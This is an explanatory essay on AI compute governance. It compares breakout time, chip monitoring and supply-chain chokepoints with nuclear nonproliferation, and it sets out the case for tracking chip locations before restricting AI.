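Once a model has been trained, other parties would have to stop people from running it, which is much harder than preventing its training. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. For anyone who receives a copy, the breakout time is only the time it takes to set up those few chips.

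The closest nuclear equivalent to published model weights is a leaked weapon design. Sastry and colleagues argue that such information has often not been enough for a state to build a bomb, because the state still needs the material. But published weights let a person with moderate expertise skip the expensive training. An AI agreement therefore has to prevent the first breakout anywhere, whereas a nuclear agreement can survive one like North Korea's, which did not give other countries any plutonium.

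### Ordinary use and physical signs

Power reactors don't need uranium enriched to 60%, so a stockpile of it is a warning in itself. But companies buy AI chips for ordinary business, so a growing stock of chips doesn't show that a government is preparing to break an agreement, even though it shortens breakout time for AI.

Inspectors have to check what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. Baker found no nuclear precedent for this, since nuclear inspectors have never had to detect a violation using only limited access to software and computer hardware. Strict rules would also disrupt ordinary uses of AI. Barnett expects resistance to such rules to grow as people and businesses come to depend on AI, and would let them keep using existing models partly for that reason.

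Centrifuge plants that enrich uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker knew of no obvious equivalent for AI. Border guards also can't use radiation detectors to find smuggled chips. Heat and power use help to find data centres, but only the larger ones.

### Who can make more chips?

The best argument that compute is easier to control than fissile material is that its supply chain depends on fewer companies. Each type of dual-use equipment covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced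 processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory they need.

If these companies stopped supplying a country, it would struggle to replace them. Barnett notes that new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. A country with few chips therefore has a long and fairly predictable breakout time, provided it can't buy, steal or rent more. By contrast, Iran makes its own centrifuges, and inspectors lost track of how many it has made.

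This advantage applies only to future chips, not to the millions that companies already own. It would weaken if falling FLOP requirements made older or simpler chips sufficient. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that secret factories for such chips could eventually become feasible, though the factories would still be easier to find than the small data centres they supplied. Their analysis leaves out the graphics cards in home computers. Barnett says limits on compute would probably be unworkable if one of those cards could train a dangerous model.

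### The largest runs and the smallest dangerous ones

Belfield also argues that AI training will be easy to see because the runs are getting bigger. If the trends of 2024 continued, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. Only governments and the richest companies could afford it, so regulators might only have to watch five to ten companies.

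This is a good argument for regulating the most advanced models, but breakout time depends on the smallest training run that could produce a dangerous model. That run can become easier to hide even as the largest runs become easier to detect. Belfield acknowledges that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train across many sites.

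Sastry and colleagues suggested that controls on compute might delay people from getting a capability without preventing it. If so, an agreement based on FLOP limits mainly gives people time to prepare for dangerous AI. Limits on enriched uranium don't become less effective in this way, because 25 kg will matter as much in 50 years as it does now.

Barnett concludes that governments should start tracking chips before they decide whether to restrict AI. Failures in monitoring known chips can be reversed, while published algorithms and dangerous models are almost impossible to withdraw. Governments would also have no reliable signal that it was becoming too late to act. A registry of chip locations would restrict very little and would remain useful even if FLOP requirements fell slowly. A ban on AI research would be far more burdensome, and the case for it depends much more on uncertain estimates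 of how fast those requirements fall.
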